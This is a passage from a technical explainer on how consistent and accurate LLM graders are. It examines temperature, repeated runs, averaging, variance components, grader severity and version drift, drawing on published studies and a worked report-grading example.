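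Lowering the temperature helps some models much more than others. When Yagubyan repeated the pairwise comparisons at temperature 0, the average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still changed on 7 of the 29 questions, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them.

These comparisons slightly exaggerate the benefit, because Yagubyan used 50 runs at temperature 1 but only ten at temperature 0, and small samples produce lower flip rates. A fair coin would have an average flip rate of about 44% over 50 tosses and 38% over ten, since the more common side usually gets a larger share of a short series.

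Lau also found large differences between providers. At temperature 0, Gemini's variation almost disappeared, and both GPT models became clearly steadier. The two Claude models hardly improved, and Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied slightly more at 0 than at 1.

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the large essay-scoring study, supports this result for other Claude models. Sunkavalli ran the main experiment at temperature 0.7, then had 11 graders score 125 of the essays at temperature 0 to see how much of the variation would disappear. Depending on the grader, the higher temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between runs, and only one grader became fully repeatable at temperature 0. For the five mid-priced and expensive models, four of which were Claude models, the share was 44% to 61%.

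Removing 44% to 61% of the variance reduces the standard deviation by only 25% to 38%, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. If one of these graders typically varied by 40 points at temperature 0.7, it would still vary by 25 to 30 points at temperature 0. The remaining variation probably comes from rounding and batching on the provider's servers, which users can't control.

### Temperature and the ranking of texts

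In the test by Bohacek and colleagues, a higher temperature made single scores much less reliable but left the overall order almost unchanged. The rank correlation between the grader's average scores and the intended levels stayed near 0.88 at all three temperatures.

This result depends on calculating the correlation from the average of five scores, which removes some of the random variation, and on using answers from three widely separated levels. An error of one point rarely makes an extremely flattering answer score as less flattering than a dismissive one.

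A model is much more likely to put two texts in the wrong order when they are similar in quality. The table shows how often a single run would reverse the order of two texts, given the difference between their long-run average scores. These rates hold if scores follow a bell curve and both texts have the average standard deviation that Bohacek and colleagues found at each temperature.

| Difference between the average scores | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
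|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 point | Under 0.1% | 12% | 24% |
| 0.5 points | Under 0.1% | 27% | 36% |

Temperature therefore matters a lot if the organization has to choose between reports like X and Y, but little if it only wants to separate excellent reports from poor ones.

The low figures for temperature 0 mean that the grader will repeat its order nearly every time, whether or not that order is right. The grader may also give both texts the same score.

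### Temperature and accuracy

Haldar and Hockenmaier compared human labels for the SummaC summaries with labels produced in three ways: with sampling turned off (equivalent to a temperature of 0), from single runs with sampling, and by majority vote of three such runs. The figures are the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing would get 50%.

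| Grader | No sampling | One sampled run (standard deviation between runs) | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.4% | 59.1% (2.1) | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, smaller version | 69.3% | 69.8% (0.5) | 72.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.2% | 79.4% (0.3) | 80.6% |

There is only thin evidence for Haldar and Hockenmaier's conclusion that turning sampling off makes a grader less accurate. Single sampled runs were only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate than runs with sampling off, which is no more than the ordinary variation between runs. All three differences point the same way, so there may be a small real effect. The majority vote helped more, by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single sampled run, but voting can't help a grader that always gives the same answer.

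Yamauchi and colleagues also favor sampling, for similar reasons. With full criteria and a reference answer, these were the correlations with human scores on BiGGen Bench:

| Grader | One run at temperature 0 | Most common of five sampled scores | Mean of five sampled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.666 |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.664 |
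| Llama 3.1 70B, with reasoning | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.641 |

This comparison sets five sampled runs against one run at temperature 0, so both the temperature and the number of runs change. The improvement may come entirely from combining several scores. For GPT-4o, more than half of the improvement appears only when averaging the five scores instead of taking the most common score.

The two studies give little reason to think that a single score is more accurate at temperature 1 than at temperature 0, but they do give a reason to prefer sampling when the designer plans to combine several runs.

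Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentJudgeBench* that temperature hardly changed how accurately language models judged whether an AI agent had sent the right instructions to other software, in the right order. They measured accuracy as agreement with a program that scored the same instructions against a known solution. When Qwen3 32B graded at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1, its agreement with the program changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. A second model's agreement changed by at most 0.25 points. The test did not include temperature 0.

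The format of the prompt mattered more. When Verma and colleagues replaced a free-form prompt with one that had a rubric for each aspect and required structured output, Qwen3 32B's agreement rose by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With a different grader and a different agent, however, the structured prompt raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 points on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones. The task has right answers, so the results may not apply to aspects such as readability.

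Temperature usually has little effect on a grader's average score. Sunkavalli found that each of the 11 graders' average scores changed by at most 9 points out of 1,000 between temperatures 0 and 0.7. Lau's averages were also broadly the same at both temperatures. So a grader that is too harsh at one temperature will generally be about as harsh at another.

In the study by Wardatzky and colleagues, average ratings for each quality across all 14 graders changed by less than 0.03 points between temperatures 0 and 0.3. But one grader, Cogito 2.1, gave ratings 0.42 points higher at 0.3, a large change on a scale from 1 to 5 for such a small adjustment. An organization that changes the temperature partway through a project should check whether the average score has moved, because a change in the grader could otherwise look like a change in the reports.

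### Why the studies give such different numbers

No single alpha describes how consistent Llama 3.1 70B is. Its alpha was 0.33 in the study by Haldar and Hockenmaier and 0.81 in the one by Yamauchi and colleagues. The rubric alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because alpha was still 0.76 when Yamauchi and colleagues removed the criteria and the reference answer. Haldar and Hockenmaier asked for a yes-or-no label on factual consistency, while Yamauchi and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 5 on varied chatbot tasks. The sampling settings may also have differed.

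The similarity of the texts is one of the best-documented reasons for such differences. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected two sets of answers to the same 650 questions. The six answers to each question came from six models of very different ability in the easier set, and from a single model in the harder set. Each grader compared every pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and Feng and colleagues counted how often the two verdicts conflicted.

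| Grader | Answers from six different models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| Two different people | 15% | 33% |

Every grader was much less consistent on the harder set, and so were people. The figures include the effect of answer order as well as random variation between runs. They still help explain why Yagubyan, who chose closely matched answers, found so many unstable verdicts, while Bohacek and colleagues, who chose extremes, found such a stable ranking.

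Different scales also make studies look less alike than they are. The next table converts the standard deviations to a scale from 1 to 5:

| Source | Temperature | Original scale | Standard deviation | On a scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wardatzky and colleagues, three steadiest graders | 0.3 | 1 to 5 | Below 0.16 | Below 0.16 |
| *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 graders | 0.7 | 0 to 1,000 | 43 | 0.17 |
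| Yagubyan, two graders | 1 | 1 to 10 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Bohacek and colleagues, one grader | 1 | Probably up to 10 | 1.01 | About 0.4 |
| Wardatzky and colleagues, MiniMax M2.5 | 0.3 | 1 to 5 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

If a grader always gives a text one of two neighboring scores, a standard deviation of 0.17 means that about one run in 30 differs from the usual score. At 0.27, about one run in 13 does, and at 0.5 the two scores are equally common.

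The figure for the essays is low partly because it describes a total of five aspect scores, in which random errors can cancel. If the five scores varied independently, each would have a standard deviation of about 0.39 on a scale from 1 to 5. To compare a published figure with their own grader's, readers therefore need to know whether it refers to one aspect or to a total.

Newer models are often more consistent, but not always. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, Qwen3 32B was far more consistent than Llama 3.1 70B, an older model with more than twice as many parameters. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4.1-mini scored single answers more reliably than the older GPT-4o-mini. But its pairwise verdicts flipped about as often as the older model's at temperature 1, and more often at temperature 0.

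Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and measurements for the strongest models of late 2026 are hard to find. The most recent figure is from Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, in which GPT-5.6 Luna changed 14% of its verdicts on identical requests. The results at temperature 1 are the relevant ones for models like Luna, whose temperature is fixed at 1.

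## How many runs are needed, and what does averaging buy?

Averaging repeated runs brings a grader's score closer to its own long-run average, which may itself be wrong. The number of runs needed depends on how much the grader's scores for the same text vary and how small a difference between texts matters.

### The variance of a weighted total

When a grader scores one report again and again, each aspect score has an error, meaning its distance from the average over endless runs. The error in the total is the weighted sum of these errors, so its variance has the same form as the variance between reports:

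$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{run}}(T) = \sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\,\rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the repeated scores for aspect $i$, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the errors for aspects $i$ and $j$ in the same run.

Suppose every aspect score in the running example has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs. If the errors are independent, the variance of the total is $0.25 \times (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.09$, so its standard deviation is 0.30. If the errors always rise and fall together, the second sum adds 0.16, which raises the variance to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.50.

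Averaging $n$ independent runs divides the variance by $n$ and the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. The table also shows how often the averages would rank two reports in the wrong order if their long-run totals were 0.2 apart and the errors followed a bell curve.

| Runs | Standard deviation, independent errors | Wrong order | Standard deviation, errors move together | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
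| 1 | 0.30 | 32% | 0.50 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 21% | 0.29 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 15% | 0.22 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 7% | 0.16 | 19% |
| 20 | 0.07 | 2% | 0.11 | 10% |

Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many runs, so the first few help most.

The organization can use this without estimating any correlations. It can calculate the total for each run and take the standard deviation of those totals, which already reflects any correlation between the errors. Three runs of one report give a poor estimate, but averaging the variances over 50 reports gives a good one.

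Grading each aspect in a separate call should make the errors more independent, but it requires more calls. With 15 calls, the organization can grade the whole rubric 15 times or each aspect five times. Both plans give a standard deviation of about 0.13 if errors within a call are perfectly correlated, and grading the whole rubric gives a lower one if the correlation is any weaker.

It is fairer to compare the two methods at equal cost, because a call for one aspect is shorter than a call for the whole rubric. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, separate calls cost at most 1.8 times as much as one call for the whole rubric. At that price, five runs with separate calls cost as much as nine runs with the whole rubric. The averaged total then has a standard deviation of 0.13 with separate calls. With the whole rubric, it is 0.17 if errors within a call are perfectly correlated and 0.14 if their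 correlation is 0.5. Steadier totals are therefore a weak reason to score the aspects separately.

### Mean, median and majority vote

The mean of several totals equals the total of the mean aspect scores, so the program can average at either step. With medians, the choice of step can change the result. Suppose three runs give report X scores of (4, 3, 5), (3, 4, 5) and (3, 3, 5). The totals are 3.8, 3.8 and 3.4, with a median of 3.8. The median aspect scores are 3, 3 and 5, which give a total of 3.4. The mean is 3.67 either way.

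The median is less sensitive than the mean to a single wild score. If a grader gives a 4 five times and the program misreads one of them as 0, the mean falls to 3.2 and the median stays at 4. Catching the misread score is better, though, because the median discards useful information. The scores 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and the scores 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 have the same median and the same most common score, but their means are 3.6 and 4.4. This probably explains why the mean did best in the tests by Yamauchi and colleagues and usually beat the most probable score in those by Wang, Zhang and Choi.

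For a yes-or-no verdict, the program can take a majority vote. The table shows how often the majority is right if the runs are independent:

| Chance that one run is right | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

Voting across runs makes the grader's usual verdict more likely to be the final one, so it lowers accuracy on texts where that verdict is wrong. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) describes a way to estimate the overall effect with little computation. The method is to run the model twice on each of a set of examples with known answers and record how often both runs are right.

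Suppose a grader is right in 70% of runs. If it has a 70% chance of being right on every text, two runs are both right 49% of the time, and a vote of three raises accuracy to 78%. If it is always right on 70% of the texts and always wrong on the rest, two runs are both right 70% of the time, and voting changes nothing. Most graders will fall between these cases, and the results from two runs put bounds on how much accuracy a larger vote could add.

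Taking a majority vote over a few runs seems to help a little. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test of factual consistency, the majority vote of three runs was more accurate than the best single run for two of the three graders. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which covers checklists for the work of AI agents, recommends starting with three to five votes because returns diminish after that.

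Averaging scores can appear to help much more. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) used about 1,750 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one good answer and three worse ones. The grader scored every answer from 1 to 10 at temperature 1, and the program chose the answer with the highest mean score.

| Grader | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, mean of eight runs | Cost of eight runs (one GPT-5.4 run = 1) |
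|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Three runs gave about 70% of the gain from averaging. Eight runs cost less than eight times as much as one because the provider charged for the prompt only once. Averaging helped the cheaper graders most, and eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini beat a single run of GPT-5.4 by 7.5 points for slightly more money.

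Lail and Markham, however, counted every tie as a wrong answer, which exaggerates the benefit of averaging. For GPT-5.4, averaging eight runs reduced ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. If every tie had been between the good answer and one other, breaking ties by coin toss would have raised accuracy to 81.9% for a single run and 83.8% for the mean of eight. The improvement in judgment could be as small as about 2 points. Averaging is still useful to anyone who has to pick a winner, because it breaks most ties.

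GPT-5.4's scores varied between runs even at temperature 0, so averaging them still raised its accuracy, from 72.5% to 77.1%. The gain was about twice as large at temperature 1. Adding one sentence to the prompt about what mattered for the type of question, such as valid reasoning in math, improved accuracy beyond what averaging alone achieved. With eight runs, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.5% to 83.6% at almost no cost.

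### Variance components and dependability

A *variance component* is the part of the variation in scores due to one source. To separate the sources, researchers have several graders score every text several times. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli did this with 12 graders, 977 Portuguese essays and three runs:

| Source | Share of variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% | Some essays score higher on average than others on the same topic |
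| Grader | 16.7% | Some graders are harsher than others |
| Grader by essay | 14.3% | Graders disagree about which essays are better |
| Run | 7.8% | A grader gives the same essay different scores |
| Essay topic | 3.5% | Average scores differ between topics |
| Grader by topic | 1.0% | Graders are harsher on some topics than on others |

The *dependability coefficient* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between texts. For the average of $k$ runs by one grader, Sunkavalli calculates it as

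$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}/k}$$

The coefficient is 0.88 for one run and 0.94 for two, using the average figures for all 12 graders. Nine graders reached a common target of 0.80 with one run, and the other three, all Amazon Nova models, needed two. These results are for temperature 0.7.

The formula counts only variation between runs as error and takes the choice of grader as fixed, so it measures how consistent one grader is with itself. If the organization could just as well have chosen another grader, differences between graders also count as error. The next table applies the essay study's components to that situation, for essays on one topic. A grader's harshness affects the scores but not the ranking, because a harsh grader lowers every essay's score.

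| Design | Calls per essay | Coefficient for scores | Coefficient for rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, one run | 1 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| One grader, three runs | 3 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| One grader, unlimited runs | No limit | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Three graders, one run each | 3 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Averaging three graders improves both coefficients far more than averaging three runs of one grader, with the same number of calls. It even improves them more than unlimited runs of one grader would, because repeated runs don't average out that grader's harshness or preferences. The averaged scores can still be wrong, since graders can share errors.

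### Why one run can be enough and eleven too few

For closely matched pairs of answers, Yagubyan estimated how many runs a majority vote needs to match a grader's most common verdict across 50 runs.

| Pairs of answers | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 11 |
| Pairs with stable verdicts | 1 | 3 |
| Pairs with unstable verdicts | 15 | More than 50 |

This is consistent with the essay study, which needed only one or two runs because its essays ranged from poor to excellent. Their long-run scores had a standard deviation of about 117 points out of 1,000, compared with 43 points between runs of the same essay. A single run is enough to sort essays that differ this much, but the same graders would put two essays with long-run scores 20 points apart in the wrong order 37% of the time. Ordering that pair correctly 95% of the time would take about 26 runs of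 each essay.

Some pairs of answers are too close to be worth settling with more runs. If a grader picks one answer in 80% of runs, the majority of seven runs will favor that answer at least 95% of the time. If it picks that answer in only 55% of runs, reaching the same reliability takes about 270 runs. Long before then, it is sensible to conclude that the grader does not clearly favor either answer.

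For a set of scores, rearranging the dependability formula gives the number of runs needed to reach a chosen coefficient $\phi$:

$$k = \frac{\phi}{1-\phi} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}$$

Suppose the organization's totals for the same report have a standard deviation of 0.30 between runs, and it wants a coefficient of 0.80. One run is enough if the long-run totals of its reports have a standard deviation of 0.6, but it needs nine runs if the reports are fairly similar, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

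The organization can also give some reports more runs than others. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) give each new run to the text whose average is least certain, measured by its variance between runs divided by its number of runs so far. Suppose two reports' scores have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6 between runs, and ten runs are available. With five runs each, the averages have standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.27. With one run for the first report and nine for the second, both are 0.20, so the larger standard deviation falls.

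Saha and colleagues compared dividing runs equally and unequally among 1,000 chatbot answers, using two small graders and four aspects. They measured the largest error in any answer's average score. When GPT-4.1 nano graded helpfulness, this error was 0.29 with 100,000 runs divided equally and 0.27 with 50,000 divided unequally. The 50,000 unequally divided runs did at least as well as the 100,000 equally divided ones in four of the eight combinations of grader and aspect, and somewhat worse in the other four.

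Even the smaller budget was 50 runs per answer, and the method used about 20 of those to estimate the variances before it began giving some answers more runs than others. With a budget of five runs per report, the organization would do better with a simple rule, such as grading every report three times and adding runs where the result affects a decision.

Unstable scores are only a weak sign of wrong ones. Lail and Markham checked whether a small grader's scores varied more on the questions it got wrong. A randomly chosen wrong verdict had more variable scores than a randomly chosen right one about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Extra runs on unstable texts make their average scores more precise, but they don't correct mistakes that the grader makes consistently.

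### More texts, prompts or graders

Often the organization will want an average over many reports, for example to see whether reports have improved since last year. Each source of error then shrinks with the number of times the design samples it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula whose main terms are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text} \times \text{grader}}}{NM} + \dots + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVMR}$$

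for $N$ texts, $V$ wordings of the prompt, $M$ graders and $R$ runs. The variance between runs is divided by the total number of calls, so it is usually tiny already. Suppose one grader scores 100 reports once, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between runs. Variation between runs then adds an error of only 0.03 to the average. If graders' harshness has a standard deviation of 0.4, the choice of grader adds an error of 0.4, however many reports there are.

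The formula also shows that, for a fixed number of calls, grading more texts is better than repeating runs when more texts are available. Grading 100 texts three times or 300 texts once takes 300 calls and gives the same run term, but the text term is smaller with 300 texts. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for a measure of how its graders respond, although in that case repeats also reduce one component of the noise between calls.

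Messing applied the full formula to a safety benchmark in which three graders judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. Differences between graders made up 43.8% of the variance of the average, and their disagreements over particular responses made up another 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% on its own, but its different effects on different graders contributed 12.4%.

| Design for the 141 responses | Cost | Reduction in standard error |
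|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one grader, one run | 1 | None |
| Three prompts, three graders, one run | 9 times | 49% |
| Five prompts, three graders, eight runs | 120 times | 5% more than the design above |

The main source of variance differs between tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no grader, questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. A plan that repeated every question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of Messing's plan, which first added questions and then wordings of the prompt. A small pilot that varies every source can show where to spend the budget.

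Collecting more data without varying the grader can even make the results more misleading. Messing used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, to estimate an average over three graders and five prompts. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals calculated from one grader and one prompt contained that average only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons, because the extra data had narrowed them around the average for that one grader and prompt. Someone interested in only one particular grader would not count this as an error. But the combined scores also agreed with individual human votes 72.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single grader.

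Scoring more texts makes the score more exact for whatever produced them, such as a writer, a department or an AI system, but not for any single text. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) studied scores for writers. Thirty students of Chinese each wrote two stories and two emails. Two trained people and seven models from 2022 to 2024, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0, scored all 120 texts.

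With two tasks of each type and two graders, the coefficient for ranking students was 0.81 for human graders and 0.71 for models. Going from one grader to two helped clearly, but a third added little. More tasks helped throughout, because many students did well on one task and badly on another. Song and colleagues' variance components for the emails show how much this matters for a fixed number of gradings by models:

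| Design for each student | Gradings | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One email, four graders | 4 | 0.39 |
| Two emails, two graders | 4 | 0.51 |
| Four emails, one grader | 4 | 0.60 |

Adding a grader can also lower the coefficient. For emails, one person and one model together ranked students more reliably than one person and two models, because the second model reduced the person's weight from a half to a third. Weighting the graders differently could have avoided this.

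### The ceiling for a single grader

When the subjects are AI systems, a researcher can always add more test questions. Anand shows that this can't make up for having only one grader. The study covered 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each, and its nine graders scored the systems' answers from 0 to 5. The coefficient for ranking the systems is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

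where the error is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system} \times \text{grader}}}{M} + \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{system} \times \text{question}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{all three}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{MR}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{system}}$ is the variance between systems, and $N$, $M$ and $R$ are the numbers of questions, graders and runs. The first error term comes from graders favoring different systems. The bracketed terms come from systems doing well on different questions, preferences that depend on both the grader and the question, and variation between runs.

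With one grader and more and more questions, everything in the brackets is divided by an ever larger $N$ and vanishes, but the first term stays the same. The coefficient approaches a ceiling:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}} + \sigma^2_{\text{system} \times \text{grader}}}$$

If a grader likes one system's style, for example, extra questions only measure that preference more exactly. Extra runs don't help either.

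MT-Bench's ceiling was 0.600 with all nine graders, so the graders' disagreement about the systems was two-thirds as large as the variance between the systems. But the nine included a deliberately weak grader, an outdated one, and a second copy of one model from another provider. The six current graders gave a ceiling of 0.798 (uncertainty range 0.68 to 0.87). Anand treats the six-grader figure as the main result, and it is the better guide for anyone choosing a grader now.

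| Questions | Ceiling, nine graders | Ceiling, six current graders | Current graders needed for 0.80 | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 5 | 0.63 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Anand's selected questions | 0.746 | 0.929 | 1 | 1.24 |

The number of graders needed is for 30 questions and three runs. The last column is the smallest difference between two systems' average scores that would be distinguishable from error at the usual 95% level, $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$. It is calculated for 30 questions, one run and one grader from the panel of nine, so it is probably too large for a good current grader. On MT-Bench, averages of 3.5 and 4.0 would be too close to tell apart. Even with unlimited questions, the smallest detectable difference would be between 0.40 and 1.09 points,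 depending on the set.

Anand's questions need the largest gap but also have the highest ceiling with current graders. Anand chose them to separate the systems, whose average scores span 2.63 points on this set and only 1.09 on MT-Bench.

A better scoring method can raise the ceiling without extra graders. Anand kept the same MT-Bench questions, systems and eight graders but replaced a general rubric with the benchmark's own prompt, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers. This raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of graders needed to reach 0.80 from 18 to 3.

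For a fixed number of calls, the best design always ran each grader once per question. With 120 calls per system on MT-Bench, the best design used 30 questions and four graders, and with 1,080 calls it used 108 questions and ten graders. The graders have to be different models. Using the same model from two providers is close to running it twice, because the two versions disagreed only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as different models did.

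### Comparing answers in pairs

The ceiling rises almost to 1 when graders choose between two answers instead of scoring each one alone. Anand had four graders compare 12 systems' answers with those of one fixed system, GPT-4o mini, on 24 questions and in both orders. The ceiling was 0.986, ranging from 0.934 to 1.000. It was still at least 0.954 without the systems from 2023, which were easy to tell apart from the rest. The panel is too small to compare this ceiling exactly with the others, but the difference is large. One likely reason is that graders don't have to agree on how to use a scale.

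In pairwise grading, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This bias differed between systems and reached 25 points for one, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it. Running every comparison in both orders balances it out but doubles the number of comparisons.

Small differences are still hard to detect when the ceiling is high, because each comparison gives only a win or a loss. With one grader judging each pair in both orders, two systems' win rates had to differ by 19.1 points to be distinguishable over 30 questions, and by 10.1 points over 500. More questions help here, unlike in a design where the main problem is disagreement between graders.

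The organization could compare each of its 100 reports with one fixed reference report. This would take 200 calls to cover both orders, while comparing every possible pair in both orders would take 9,900. But each report would be compared with the reference only once in each order, so many reports would end up with the same result. Anand's systems each had a win rate over many answers, whereas each report would have only two comparisons to average.

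## Which errors remain after averaging?

Averaging only reduces errors that change from run to run. If a grader always scores polished reports half a point too high, the average of ten runs will also be about half a point too high.

The score for text $t$ in run $r$ has four parts:

$$x_{tr} = q_t + b + d_t + e_{tr}$$

Here $q_t$ is the score the text deserves, $b$ is the grader's average error across all texts, $d_t$ is a further error that it makes on this text every time, and $e_{tr}$ is the random error in this run. The average of $n$ independent runs has an expected squared error of

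$$(b + d_t)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n}$$

Suppose report X deserves a total of 3.8, but the grader's long-run average for it is 3.3, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between runs. The typical error is 0.58 with one run and 0.51 with the average of ten, and more runs cannot bring it below 0.50. Ten runs would give a 95% interval of roughly 3.1 to 3.5, which is narrow but excludes the deserved total of 3.8.

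The error $b$ shifts every report equally, so it can push reports below a pass mark but can't change their order. The error $d_t$ depends on features such as a report's length or style, so it can change the order. Nobody can observe $q_t$ directly for a quality like readability, so most studies use human scores instead, which also contain errors.

### Severity

A grader's severity is its consistent tendency to score lower than a reference. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay study described earlier, graders differed most in severity. On the Portuguese essays, which were scored from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B's scores averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below it. The other ten graders fell in between, all below the reference. This 219-point range is equivalent to nearly 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

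The correlations with human scores barely hinted at this. They were between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 graders, and the harshest grader's correlation (0.53) was slightly higher than the most lenient one's (0.50). The reason is in the formula for a correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})(y_t - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2 \sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson correlation uses only each score's distance from the rater's own mean, so it misses a constant offset between raters. If people give four reports 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a grader gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the grader's mean is one point lower, but the distances are the same and the correlation is 1. Rank correlations also miss the offset because they use only the order of the scores.

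Severity matters most when a score is compared with a fixed standard. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 4 out of 6 for one set of English essays and used one trained person's scores as the reference. Essays that passed by the reference but failed under a grader made up 11% to 86% of the set, depending on the grader, with a median of 66%. For a second trained person, the figure was only 4%.

All 11 graders of the English essays were harsher than the human raters on all four sets, but their order of severity differed from the order on the Portuguese essays. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest on the Portuguese essays, was sixth harshest on average on the English ones, and Llama 3.3 70B went from lenient to 19% of the scale below the human scores. Rewording the English rubric also changed the order considerably. An organization therefore can't look up a grader's severity in a published table and subtract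 it from its own scores.

Language model graders may score lower than people because people follow conventions that the rubric leaves out. If human raters have learned that a 4 allows for a few minor mistakes and the rubric doesn't mention this, a grader that applies the rubric literally will seem harsh. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest this explanation because all three of their language model graders gave lower average scores than the human raters on six of seven sets of texts with ordered levels. On the essays by language learners, people put 36% of the scores in the top two levels, and no language model grader put more than about 4% there. Rounding explains part of this gap, because nearly half of the human averages fell halfway between two levels and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up.

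### New versions of a model

A grader's severity can change when its provider releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays:

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
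| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they had no common direction, even within one model family. The first Sonnet update made the grader more lenient and the second made it much harsher, a reversal nobody could have predicted.

A drop of 133 points would equal about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. If the organization in the running example graded last year's reports with the older model and this year's with the newer one, its writers would seem to have become much worse. Averaging more runs would make this false decline look more certain.

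These results apply to models as one cloud service provided them. The provider may have changed its software along with the model, and the study can't separate the two effects. Users of that service see the scores change in either case.

### Compressed and bunched scores

A grader can also score weak texts too high and strong texts too low, which compresses the scale. On the Portuguese essays, the graders averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth.

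That comparison exaggerates the problem, because human scores contain random errors. Some essays with very low human scores deserved better, so even a perfect grader would score that group higher than people did. Sunkavalli avoided this on the English essays by sorting them by one person's scores and comparing the graders' scores with a second person's. Compression remained on two of the four sets and was absent on the third. On the fourth, which contained long stories, the graders exaggerated the differences between essays.

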